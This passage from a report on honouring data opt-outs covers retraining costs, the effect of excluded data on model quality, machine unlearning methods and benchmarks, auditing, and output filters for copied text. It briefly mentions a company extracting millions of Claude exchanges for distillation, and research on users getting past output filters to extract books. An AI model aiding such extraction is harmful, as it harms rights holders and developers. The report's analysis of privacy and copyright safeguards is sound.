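A developer may also lack records of where its data came from, because it bought a dataset from another company or merged several without tracking the source of each item. Even when it has a page's address, it may be unable to establish what the owner wants. The Apertus team treated text as usable where they found no robots.txt file. A blogger who had closed her site in 2020 could not use it to opt out in 2025, although old crawls might still contain everything she wrote. Text from sites too small to rank among the two million domains presumably stayed in as well. Gaps in the records may become more common in Europe now that the CNIL no longer tells developers to keep the address of every page they copy.

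The data can also return through the outputs of another model, including one made by a different developer. Some companies train on the outputs of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. An opt-out sent to Anthropic would have no effect on MiniMax's dataset, and Claude's answers don't list the people whose work influenced them.

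This can happen by accident too. Testers at Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu treat this as very weak evidence of distillation, because Z.ai may have collected AI-generated text from the web. Neither case shows that any particular person's data passed from one model to the next. But a developer that wanted to rule this out would have to discard everything the old model had generated, and it can't control text that other people have already posted online.

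Finally, developers often produce a new model by training an existing one a little further, so the "next model" may not be trained from scratch. Denain and Wu mention further training as one possible origin of any unreleased models that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai serve directly to customers. If the developer excludes the photographer's pictures only from the additional training, the new model still retains whatever the old one learned from them. A promise to exclude data from "future training" therefore protects the photographer much more if it covers a run that starts from random weights.

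### Is exclusion enough for one person?

Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, argues that developers should answer an erasure request by deleting the source data and excluding the person from later training runs, without retraining existing models. If the model has not memorised a person's data, removing the data's diffuse influence on the weights would do little for their privacy. An auditor can check whether a record is missing from the next dataset, but nobody can yet reliably verify that machine unlearning has removed it from a trained model. Kota thinks it is more honest for developers to promise only what they can deliver.

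The argument applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests already show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would consider retraining as part of a planned update. Kota acknowledges that the position "has not been tested in enforcement".

With those conditions, the argument is persuasive for most of the photographer's pictures. It doesn't apply to the picture of the pier if the model can reproduce it, or to the insurance claimant in the CNIL's example, whose settlement the model revealed. Kota's claim that developers can guarantee exclusion is too strong for material from the open web, given what Fan and colleagues found, but it is much more plausible for conversations stored under a user's account.

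The condition about a single person is harder to apply than it looks, because nearly every request comes from a single person. A developer could receive 10,000 requests, decide correctly each time that one person's data makes no noticeable difference, and never consider the combined effect of all 10,000 people's data. The CNIL partly avoids this problem by letting developers answer many requests with one periodic retraining run.

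Critics can also object that the developer still profits from the current model. Exclusion protects the photographer from the next use of her pictures, but the company keeps selling a product built with them and can spend the revenue on a successor. Her complaint is strongest if the training was unlawful, a case that Kota's argument does not cover. If the training was lawful, she is asking the company to give up something it was entitled to make, and her pictures probably added very little to its value. Even then, it matters to her whether the model stays on sale for six months or five years.

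### How soon developers replace a model

Leading models become outdated quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. A company that keeps selling last year's model at last year's price will therefore struggle to compete.

Large new training runs are also becoming frequent. The research group Epoch AI counts the notable models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The first was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Epoch extrapolates that there will be around 30 by the start of 2027. That total covers several companies, so it doesn't show how often any one company trains such a model. Together with the fall in costs, it suggests that the developer of a leading general-purpose model will probably have a new training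 run within a year or two, and could exclude the data from that run.

Other models may stay in use much longer. A company with a specialised model, such as one for processing insurance claims, may have no plans to train another, in which case excluding data from the next model does very little for the person who opted out. An open-weight model can also remain in use on other people's computers long after its developer has stopped working on it.

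### What retraining costs

Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4. Using Epoch's data up to July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive known training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, after adjusting for inflation. These estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish what they spend. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

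Smaller developers spend much less. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took up 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research and development computing over a year, and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Those shares come to about $32 million and $27 million, and each covers several models.

The same analysis suggests that repeating a training run costs much less than developing the model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million went to the final training runs for models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. A developer retraining an existing model already knows which design and settings work, so it could skip most of the experiments. It would still have to test the new model and repeat any fine-tuning, and the chips it used would be unavailable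 for other work.

The number of extra training runs matters far more than the exact price of each one. Suppose a run costs $100 million and the developer receives 10,000 opt-outs a year, spread evenly. The table compares four policies.

| When the developer retrains | Extra runs a year | Extra cost a year | Cost per request | Average wait for a run to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every request | 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million | None |
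| Every quarter | 4 | $400 million | $40,000 | About six weeks |
| Once a year | 1 | $100 million | $10,000 | About six months |
| When a new model is due anyway | 0 | Mostly the cost of filtering | Very little | Depends on the developer's schedule |

No company could retrain after every request. At the estimated price of Grok 4, doing so would cost $4.9 trillion a year. But the largest developers could afford one extra run a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, for all purposes including serving its customers. An extra $490 million run would have added about 5% to that quarter's spending. A second set of final runs would be a much heavier burden for a developer the size of MiniMax.

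The cost per request also depends on how many people object. With ten requests a year instead of 10,000, the annual run would cost $10 million per request. Under a test that weighs the developer's burden against one person's interests, someone who objects alone is therefore likely to get less than someone who objects along with thousands of others, even if both suffered the same harm. Once the developer has decided to retrain, though, excluding one more person's data costs almost nothing.

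The waits in the table end when training starts, so people would wait longer to see any effect. If a developer retrained once a year and then took seven months to release each model, the time OpenAI took with GPT-4, the average person would wait more than a year for a public model trained without her data.

If the developer waits for a new model that was due anyway, retraining and prospective exclusion involve the same training run and differ mainly in what happens to the old model. Under prospective exclusion, the developer may keep selling the old model for as long as it likes. For retraining to be a real remedy, the developer has to withdraw that model once the replacement is ready. Committing to a withdrawal date would give the photographer considerably more than a promise about future models, and it might cost the developer little if customers were about to switch anyway.

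### What a model loses without the data

Developers might resist even a cheap, well-timed exclusion if it made the next model worse. Fan and colleagues measured this effect as the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained with opted-out data and the same model trained without it.

Researchers trained two language models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion weights and each on 100 billion tokens. One learned from the full FineWeb-Edu dataset, and the other from a version that excluded data from websites whose owners had opted out by January 2025, which left it with 8% fewer tokens. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained with the opted-out data averaged 42.5, and the model trained without it averaged 42.8.

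The advantage of the model without the data comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2 for the model with the data. When that test is left out, the model with the data is slightly ahead, at 41.4 against 41.1. Both differences are probably noise, so the gap on these tests was close to zero, and the results don't show that removing the data improved the model.

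Fan and colleagues then simulated refusals on a much larger scale. They removed 1,158 news publishers from the already filtered dataset, which cut about another 4% of the tokens, and trained a third model, which averaged 42.6. Its score did not drop even on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where news articles should help most.

The researchers think other sites had supplied the same facts, partly by republishing the articles. If so, the exclusion did little harm to the model partly because it was incomplete. A filter that also removed the copies would serve publishers better, but it might harm the model more.

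The opted-out data did help on parts of a test of factual knowledge. The model trained without it did noticeably worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false claims that the test's designers had worded to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply much of the structured information, and that news articles help a model resist false claims.

The loss in medical knowledge appeared in a second experiment. The researchers took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out data and continued its training for another 100 billion. In one version they still excluded the opted-out data, and in others they put back the pages of major news, medical, or mathematics and science sites. The nine medical sites, which included WebMD and the publisher of the journal *JAMA*, had about 10 billion tokens in total.

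The evidence suggests that excluding the medical pages causes a small loss in performance on medical questions. Putting them back raised the score on questions from biomedical research papers from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Putting back the news or mathematics pages did not consistently improve scores in those subjects. The medical effect was less clear in a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, where the score on health and science claims rose only from 41.5 to 42.1 and the score on biomedical papers fell slightly, from 57.4 to 57.0.

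Excluding a publisher's articles also slightly reduced how much of them the model could reproduce. Fan and colleagues gave the models the openings of *New York Times* articles and compared the continuations with the originals. The average length of the longest verbatim match was 23.1 for the model trained with opted-out data and 21.3 for the model trained without it. On multiple-choice questions about facts in the articles, the share of correct answers fell from 28.9% to 27.5%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so neither model had learned much from the *Times*.

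These results may not hold for frontier models, partly because larger models memorise more readily and learn more rare facts. Excluding a publisher's data may therefore harm a larger model more and benefit the publisher more. Models with 1.5 billion weights also reason too poorly to show whether removing mathematics and science sites would harm that ability.

Each of the models trained from scratch saw only 100 billion tokens, while the filtered dataset still contained about 4.5 trillion, so removing 8% of the dataset changed which text the model saw but not how much. A frontier developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would instead have to replace the missing 8% with weaker material or train on the remaining text more times. None of these experiments involved image generators, so the photographer's developer can learn little from them.

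Apertus narrows the difference in scale but doesn't close it. Its largest model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the family approaches the best results among fully open models on multilingual tests, so a developer can honour late refusals at that size and still produce a competitive open model. But the team did not train a second 70-billion-weight model with the opted-out data included, so nobody knows how much better that model would have been. Training Apertus took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifteenth of 10²⁶, a level Grok 3 exceeded in early 2025.

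## Removing data from a trained model without full retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to produce the same result as retraining, with much less computation, by changing the existing model. How well this works depends largely on whether the developer planned for withdrawals before training. A developer that did can redo or discard one part of the model. Otherwise, it has to adjust the weights of the finished model, and nobody knows exactly which adjustments would undo what the model learned from one person.

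### Exact and approximate unlearning

Two training runs on the same dataset produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A developer therefore can't check unlearning by comparing the model's individual weights with those of a retrained model.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines successful unlearning in terms of probability. Suppose a developer trains a model on a full dataset, then removes the influence of a photographer's pictures, and repeats this process many times. The developer also trains many models from scratch without her pictures. Unlearning is exact if both processes produce the same distribution of models, so that any given model is equally likely to come from either.

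Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a model retrained without the data. For every set S of possible models, this inequality must hold, and it must also hold with U and R swapped:

Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(R ∈ S) + δ

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare cases that break the limit. If both are zero, unlearning is exact.

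*AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) explains how such a bound limits anyone's ability to detect traces of the data. If a test raises a false alarm on 5% of models that never saw the data, its chance of detecting a real trace is at most e^ε × 5% + δ. With ε at 0.1 and a negligible δ, that is about 5.5%, hardly better than guessing. With ε at 3, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains the test.

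Achille and colleagues at Amazon Web Services sort the available methods by how strong a guarantee each gives and by when the developer has to act. They call all of these methods "model disgorgement", using the term for technical methods rather than a legal order.

| Method | Guarantee that the data has no effect | When the developer acts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Certain | After the request |
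| Adjusting the weights | At best probabilistic | After the request |
| Training separate parts on separate data | Certain | Before training, then again after the request |
| Differential privacy | Probabilistic | During training only |
| Replacing the data with synthetic imitations | Certain, according to the paper | Before training only |

A late opt-out usually reaches a developer that has made no preparations, which leaves only the methods in the top two rows.

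Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single item can affect the model much. In principle, the developer then has nothing to remove when somebody objects. But the protection weakens as the number of items from one person grows. If ε is 0.1 for one picture, it can reach 3 for 30 pictures, which makes the limit in the example above useless, and the photographer has 300 pictures. The noise also makes a model worse at rare subjects. When Achille and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested the method on models with hundreds of billions of weights.

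Synthetic imitation is further from practical use. Achille and colleagues generated imitations of flower photographs and used them to train a model to recognise flowers. The model was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the originals. Even perfect imitations would not satisfy someone who objects to any use of her work, because the developer needs the originals to make them.

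### Training in shards

The best-known method for exact unlearning is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. The developer splits the dataset into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between models during training. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. When somebody withdraws an item, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains only the model that learned from it.

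Slicing reduces retraining further. The developer divides each shard into slices, trains the part-model by adding one slice at a time, and saves a copy of the weights before each addition. If the withdrawn item was in the fortieth slice of fifty, retraining can start from the copy saved just before that slice was added. For a single request, this reduces retraining by at most a third on average.

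With 20 equal shards, one request costs about 5% of a full training run. If 20 requests arrive and the developer handles them one at a time, the total is as much as a full run. Handling them together is cheaper, because some of the requests fall in the same shard. The expected share of shards that K randomly scattered requests touch, out of S shards, is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

If 20 deletion requests are spread at random across 20 equal shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 60 requests it is about 95%, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the savings from sharding end at around three requests per shard.

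"Machine Unlearning" tested a method that divides the training data into shards and trains a separate part-model on each. The tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each. The method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight removal requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. In both cases, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The results were much worse on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories, where the method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests. The share of pictures for which the right category was among the model's top five guesses also fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each part-model had seen too few examples of each category.

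The formula depends on the number of requests, not on their share of the dataset. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that these savings still matter in practice because real requests concern only about one item in a million, but in a collection of a billion pictures that is 1,000 requests. They would almost certainly affect all 20 shards, and the developer would need more than 330 shards to gain anything.

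If the developer had scattered the photographer's 300 pictures at random, they would almost certainly be in all 20 shards, and honoring her letter alone could mean retraining on every shard. The developer could avoid this by keeping each owner's files together, but reposted copies of her pier photograph could still be in other shards. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest gathering the data of people who are likely to withdraw into a few small shards, but warn that this could make the model's predictions less fair.

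*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee of exact removal holds only if people's requests don't depend on the models the developer has published. Late opt-outs often do. The photographer may be writing because she saw her pier in the output, and a published demonstration that a model leaks certain people's data could prompt all of them to write at once. The paper repairs the guarantee by changing how the developer assigns data to shards, but the developer has to make that change before training.

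### Why shards suit large language models poorly

Sharding can't help with a model that has already been trained without it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight language model from Meta. Meta did not train it in shards, so nobody can isolate what it learned from one part of the data.

A developer starting from scratch would have other reasons to avoid the method. Large language models are useful partly because a single network learns from an enormous range of text. With 20 shards, each part-model would be trained on only a twentieth of that text, and the ImageNet results suggest that performance on difficult tasks suffers when data is spread thinly. The developer would also have to store 20 models and run all of them for every answer. A vote works for deciding whether a picture shows a cat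 or a dog, but a language model would have to combine 20 sets of predictions for each word.

Retraining only the affected shards also saves too little to make removal affordable. If a full run costs $100 million, retraining one of 20 shards costs about $5 million, far more than any developer would spend on one request. If the developer instead handled 10,000 requests a year in one annual batch, the batch would affect every shard, and the developer would pay for a full run anyway.

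The method looks better for small additions to a large model. Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a model already trained on ImageNet to another image dataset, splitting only the new data into ten shards. Top-five accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This approach would suit a company that adapts a general model to its customers' records and expects some customers to opt out later, but it doesn't help people whose data was used to train the general model.

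### Adjusting the weights

To remove data from an existing model, the developer has to change the weights directly. Most methods reverse the training process described earlier. In ordinary training, the program changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the real text. Gradient ascent changes the weights to raise the loss on the text the developer wants to remove, so the model becomes less likely to produce it.

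It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. The weights that help a model recall a news article also help it write English, and too much gradient ascent destroys both abilities. Developers therefore usually combine it with further ordinary training on text they want to keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the unwanted text while limiting how far the model drifts from the original model.

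Another method, called task vectors, uses simple arithmetic. The developer trains a copy of the model on the unwanted text until it has learned it thoroughly, records how much each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the original model:

new weights = original weights − (over-trained weights − original weights)

None of these methods comes with a guarantee in terms of ε and δ. Methods with such a guarantee usually estimate how the weights would have differed without the data, make that change, and add noise to hide any error. Achille and colleagues explain that the estimate can be exact for some simple statistical models but is very hard to make for large neural networks. A rougher estimate takes less computation but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

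Damage to a model is also easy to mistake for forgetting. If a developer removes a photograph of a dog from a model that tells cats from dogs, the model should still classify the photograph as a dog, because a model that had never seen it would do the same. A model that now labels it a cat has not forgotten the photograph, and the strange error could draw attention to the item that somebody wanted removed.

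### What the benchmarks found

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how well eight methods remove data from a model and how much the methods damage it. They took a language model with 7 billion weights and trained it further on BBC articles published after its release. They then used each method to try to remove some of those articles, about 0.8 million tokens in all. For comparison, they trained another copy of the original model on only the articles they meant to keep. They ran a similar test with the Harry Potter books.

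They scored each model in several ways. The verbatim score measures how closely the model reproduces the rest of a removed article when given its opening. The knowledge score measures how well the model answers questions about the removed articles. The trace score measures whether a statistical test can distinguish removed articles from ones the model was never trained on. The ideal trace score is zero, which means the test works no better than on the retrained model. A large negative score means that traces remain, and a large positive score means that the model predicts the text of the removed articles suspiciously badly. They also tested each model with questions about the articles they had kept.

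In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026), Cong, Song and colleagues reported results on the same news test for newer methods, including their own, EASE. They also tested SimNPO, a variant of NPO presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

| Model | Verbatim score | Knowledge of removed articles | Trace score | Knowledge of kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lee and colleagues* | | | | |
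| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| *Cong and colleagues* | | | | |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.2 | 31.7 | 0 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO | 46.1 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 50.1 |
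| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 31.1 | 49.9 |

The 2024 results were discouraging. Gradient ascent alone removed everything, including the model's ability to answer questions about the articles it was supposed to keep. Adding ordinary training restored about half of that ability but made the removed articles stand out. Task vectors did almost nothing on this test. Performance on the kept articles also fell as the researchers removed more text, up to 3.3 million tokens. It fell again with each of four successive requests, and a developer that handles late opt-outs should expect successive requests.

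EASE is a clear improvement because its knowledge score for removed articles almost matches that of the retrained model, and it keeps most of the knowledge of the other articles. It still leaves a detectable difference, with a trace score of 31.1, while Lee and colleagues count only scores within plus or minus 5 as acceptable. *EvoMU* (2026) also reports a substantial reduction in traces on the news test while matching the best performance on kept articles among the methods it compared.

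Cong and colleagues explain why earlier methods struggled. If a method suppresses only the exact wording of a removed answer, the model can still give it in other words. If it suppresses the answer more broadly, it also blocks things the model could have learned from sources nobody asked to remove. Suppose a retrained model would still give a certain answer 30% of the time because other articles support it. A method that cuts this to 5% has moved the model at least 25 percentage points away from the retrained one. EASE also overshoots slightly, since its verbatim score is lower than the retrained model's, though this helps a publisher worried about copying.

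EASE corrects the model's predictions as it generates text. The developer trains two small helper models, one on both the unwanted text and similar text worth keeping, and the other on only the text worth keeping. For each possible next token, the system takes the original model's score, subtracts a multiple of the first helper's score, and adds a multiple of the second's. The difference between the helpers' scores approximates the unwanted text's effect on the original model's score.

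EASE leaves the original weights unchanged. If a court considers them to contain a copy of a work, as the Munich court did with song lyrics, EASE does not remove that copy. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can run them without the helpers. The developer must also keep a helper trained on the data that the person wanted removed. Under a strict definition, EASE is closer to an output filter than to unlearning, although it matches the retrained model's behaviour better than most methods that change the weights.

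Results also vary from one test to another. TOFU, another common benchmark, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One of its measures, forget quality, shows how closely a model's answers about removed authors resemble those of a retrained model, which scores about 1. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, EASE scored 0.99 after removing two authors, 0.92 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. SimNPO also did well on that model. Its overall score after removing two authors was 0.62, against 0.64 for retraining. On a newer Llama model with 8 billion weights it scored only 0.39, and on the BBC articles it removed little. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but they suggest that an approach that works on one model may not work on another.

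These tests are probably easier than a real late opt-out. In both MUSE and TOFU, the model learns the text to be removed during brief further training, just before the researchers try to remove it. The photographer's developer mixed her pictures with billions of others in the main training run. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) comes closer to that situation, using a language model with 2.7 billion weights. Other researchers had added random noise to the model's data while training it on 210 billion tokens, and the paper tries to remove the effects of that noise. This model is still small by current standards, and all of these benchmarks concern text.

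### Models designed for withdrawal

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea of separate parts and adapts it to a language model in which each data owner contributes a removable module. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of general web text. Each owner freezes a copy of this model and trains an additional module beside it on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data. The owner then hands over the module and keeps the data. A component called a router selects which modules process each token.

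When an owner withdraws their data, the developer deletes the owner's module and its entry in the router. This takes no further training, and nothing the module learned remains, since no other part of the model trained on that data. When Shi and colleagues removed a module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

FlexOlmo's modules combine well despite being lopsided. Achille and colleagues had warned that dividing data by subject would produce lopsided part-models that combine badly. On its own, the news module averaged 32.5 across a broad set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model, but the complete model, with the public part and seven modules, averaged 52.4. The modules seem to fit together because each was trained beside the same frozen public model. In a smaller version, leaving out that step lowered the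 average from 46.7 to 38.8.

The researchers used that smaller version, which combined general web text with mathematics, educational text and code, to measure how the design affects performance. It averaged 47.8. A comparable model trained on all the data without restrictions scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. A developer with enough computing for the longer training run therefore gives up nearly four points to make the data removable. Running the model also takes more computation. Another version with three active modules needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, although it scored 52.8 against the ordinary model's 49.8.

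A module can still leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. With the mathematics module in place, it completed 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data. The researchers advise owners of private data to train their modules with differential privacy.

FlexOlmo suits a publisher or hospital that contributes a whole collection under an agreement and may want to withdraw it when the agreement ends. It is much less useful to the photographer, because a developer that had copied her website would most likely have put her pictures in the public part, which nobody can remove without discarding the entire model. If her pictures were in an agency's module, the agency could either withdraw all its photographers' pictures or retrain the module without hers. Retraining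 a module the size of FlexOlmo's would take 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public part needed.

### When removal succeeds and the output remains

Bogen, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that even if a developer managed to remove every trace of the photographer's pictures, this would not guarantee anything about what the model produces. Generative models are valuable because they can produce things that were not in their training data, and some of those things will resemble what the developer removed. A model that has learned the format of phone numbers might produce a particular person's number even after the developer has deleted every document containing it.

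The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The dataset contained no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, and some of these showed him. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model drew a recognisable one. To prevent this by removing data, the developers would have had to find and remove every holiday snapshot with the character in it, and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice, including a great deal that nobody had objected to.

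Achille and colleagues accept the same facts but don't regard them as a failure. They write that a model may go on producing outputs similar to the removed data and that "this is not a bug". Some sentences are the likely answer to a question, whether or not the model was trained on them. Exact unlearning succeeds, by definition, if the model behaves like one trained without the data, whatever it produces. Blocking every similar output would make the model behave differently from one trained without the data, which could reveal that the data had once been in the training set.

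Which view is more useful depends on what the person wants. If the photographer objects to a company learning from her work without permission, removal gives her what she asked for, even if the model still draws wrecked piers. Bogen and colleagues agree that when the complaint is about consent, controlling the outputs may be irrelevant. But the insurance claimant in the CNIL's example wants people to stop seeing the details of his settlement. He has little reason to care whether the model memorised them or inferred them, so a test of the outputs matters more to him than a proof about the weights.

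Unlearning also doesn't undo the original copying. In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer would still be liable for that copying even if unlearning worked perfectly, making the model's outputs statistically identical to those of a retrained one. They contrast this with work by Marino and colleagues (2025), who treat unlearning as a possible tool for complying with regulation.

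The argument is sound where the original copying was unlawful, but Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that it was, and the two Californian rulings of June 2025 found the training itself lawful. Unlearning could also affect what a developer may do next, for instance by making a model anonymous under the EDPB's test, without excusing the developer's past conduct.

### Proving it to an outsider

The photographer would need some way to know that the developer had kept its promise. Even with a complete copy of the model's weights, she could not work out which pictures the developer had used. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data can have different weights, while models trained on different data can end up with the same ones. The proof has to come from the procedure, and their definition assumes that the developer follows it honestly.

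Testing the outputs is easier but less conclusive. Someone who has opted out might ask the model for a picture of a storm-damaged pier a hundred times and never see her photograph, but a different request could still reproduce it. Bogen and colleagues also caution that knowledge a method appears to have removed can return.

Statistical tests for traces of removed data work in a benchmark because the researchers have a retrained model to compare with and similar articles that they know were not in the training data. An outsider has neither. Morris and colleagues predict that nobody can reliably tell whether an average item was in a modern language model's training data. If they are right, finding no trace after unlearning is very weak evidence that the data was removed, because the same test might have found none before.

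With sharded training, an auditor with access to the developer's records could check which shard held the person's files, confirm that the files are gone, and inspect the record of the new training run. This check is reliable only if the records are complete and the developer found every copy of the files. Methods that adjust the weights have no equivalent check, because a record that the developer ran the procedure doesn't show that it worked.

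With FlexOlmo, a data owner can train a module on her own computers without handing over the data, so she knows that the developer did not get it from her. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can check whether her module is still among them. She would still have to trust that nobody had collected the same material elsewhere and used it to train another part of the model.

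## Blocking the data from appearing in outputs

An output filter is software around a model that stops certain content from reaching the user and leaves the weights unchanged. The developer only has to recognise a person's data when it appears in an output, not locate it in the weights or show that unlearning has removed it. The developer can also add a filter to a model already in use, without further training. A filter may be enough for the insurance claimant in the CNIL's example, who objects to people seeing the details of his settlement.

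### Where the filter acts

Developers can check the user's request, the output while the model is producing it, or the finished output. Many services combine these checks.

The software can check a request before the model runs, either by searching for forbidden words or by using a second model to judge what the user wants. But this check can miss some risks. Someone who asks for "a pier after a storm", without mentioning the photographer or her picture, may still receive a near-copy of the picture.

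Checking during generation suits text because a language model writes one token at a time. If the next token would complete a passage from a protected collection, the software blocks it and the model has to continue with a different one.

Software can compare the whole finished text or picture with the protected material. If it finds a match, it can withhold the output, have another model rewrite it, or show the user where the match comes from. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) cites Google guidelines that describe checking both the request and the image for celebrities.

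Determined users can sometimes get past these safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), for example, measures how much of each book researchers could extract nearly word for word from commercial models.

### Matching text exactly

To recognise copied text, the developer first cuts the protected collection into short overlapping runs of characters. With four-character runs, for example, "abcdef" gives "abcd", "bcde" and "cdef". *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses runs of 25 characters and ignores differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals.

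The developer then records the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact row of bits that doesn't store the text itself. All the bits start at zero. Several formulas convert each run into positions in the row, and the software sets the bits there to one. To check a new run, the software applies the same formulas. If any of the bits at those positions is still zero, the run can't be in the collection. If all of them are one, the run is probably in the collection, but other runs may have set the same bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses an exact match, but it sometimes flags a run that isn't in the collection. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) used a Bloom filter to check text during generation, and built it in a single pass over the training data.

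The software joins consecutive matching runs, each starting one character after the last, into one quotation. With 25-character runs, k consecutive matches make a quotation of 25 + k − 1 characters, so 76 matches make 100 characters.

The developer must also decide how long a quotation has to be before the filter blocks it. Suppose the protected collection contains *Winnie-the-Pooh* and a newspaper's archive. One 133-character sentence in the book describes Pooh's breakfast as "a simple meal of marmalade spread lightly over a honey-comb or two". If a model reproduces the sentence but writes "honeycomb" without the hyphen, the longest unbroken match drops to 81 characters. The newspaper's articles often contain the full name of a court. The table shows what a filter that counts punctuation would do with each of these.

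| Text in the output | Longest match | Minimum of 50 characters | Minimum of 100 | Minimum of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "United States District Court for the Northern District of California" | 68 | Wrongly blocks | Allows | Allows |
| The sentence about Pooh's breakfast, exactly | 133 | Blocks | Blocks | Lets through |
| The same sentence with "honeycomb" | 81 | Blocks | Lets through | Lets through |

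A minimum of 75 characters would happen to get all three right, but a longer official name or a change nearer the middle of the sentence would make it fail. Ignoring punctuation solves the hyphen problem, but if the model replaced "marmalade" with "jam", the longest match would still be only about 80 characters.

Small changes of this kind are common enough to matter. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimated that a language model had zero probability of reproducing that same sentence exactly, but a 64% probability of reproducing it with up to two small edits.

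Even so, matching can sharply reduce long quotations. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the openings of news articles and compared its continuations with the originals. Without protection, the longest copied run was 542 characters. Blocking during generation cut this to 73. Their system, BloomScrub, cut it to 54 by finding the quotations in the finished text and having a model reword them. On a second set of articles, the longest run was 314 characters without protection, 164 with blocking and 50 with BloomScrub.

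BloomScrub repeats the rewording until no quotation exceeds the limit, and it can refuse to answer if this fails. Rewording also reduced the model's usefulness less than blocking during generation did. On factual questions about the first set of articles, the model scored 47.9 without protection, 47.8 with BloomScrub and 45.0 with blocking during generation. But BloomScrub's guarantee covers only long verbatim quotations, so it doesn't help a publisher who fears that readers will read a summary instead of visiting its site.

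### GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has a filter of this kind. In June 2022, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company began letting programmers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace.

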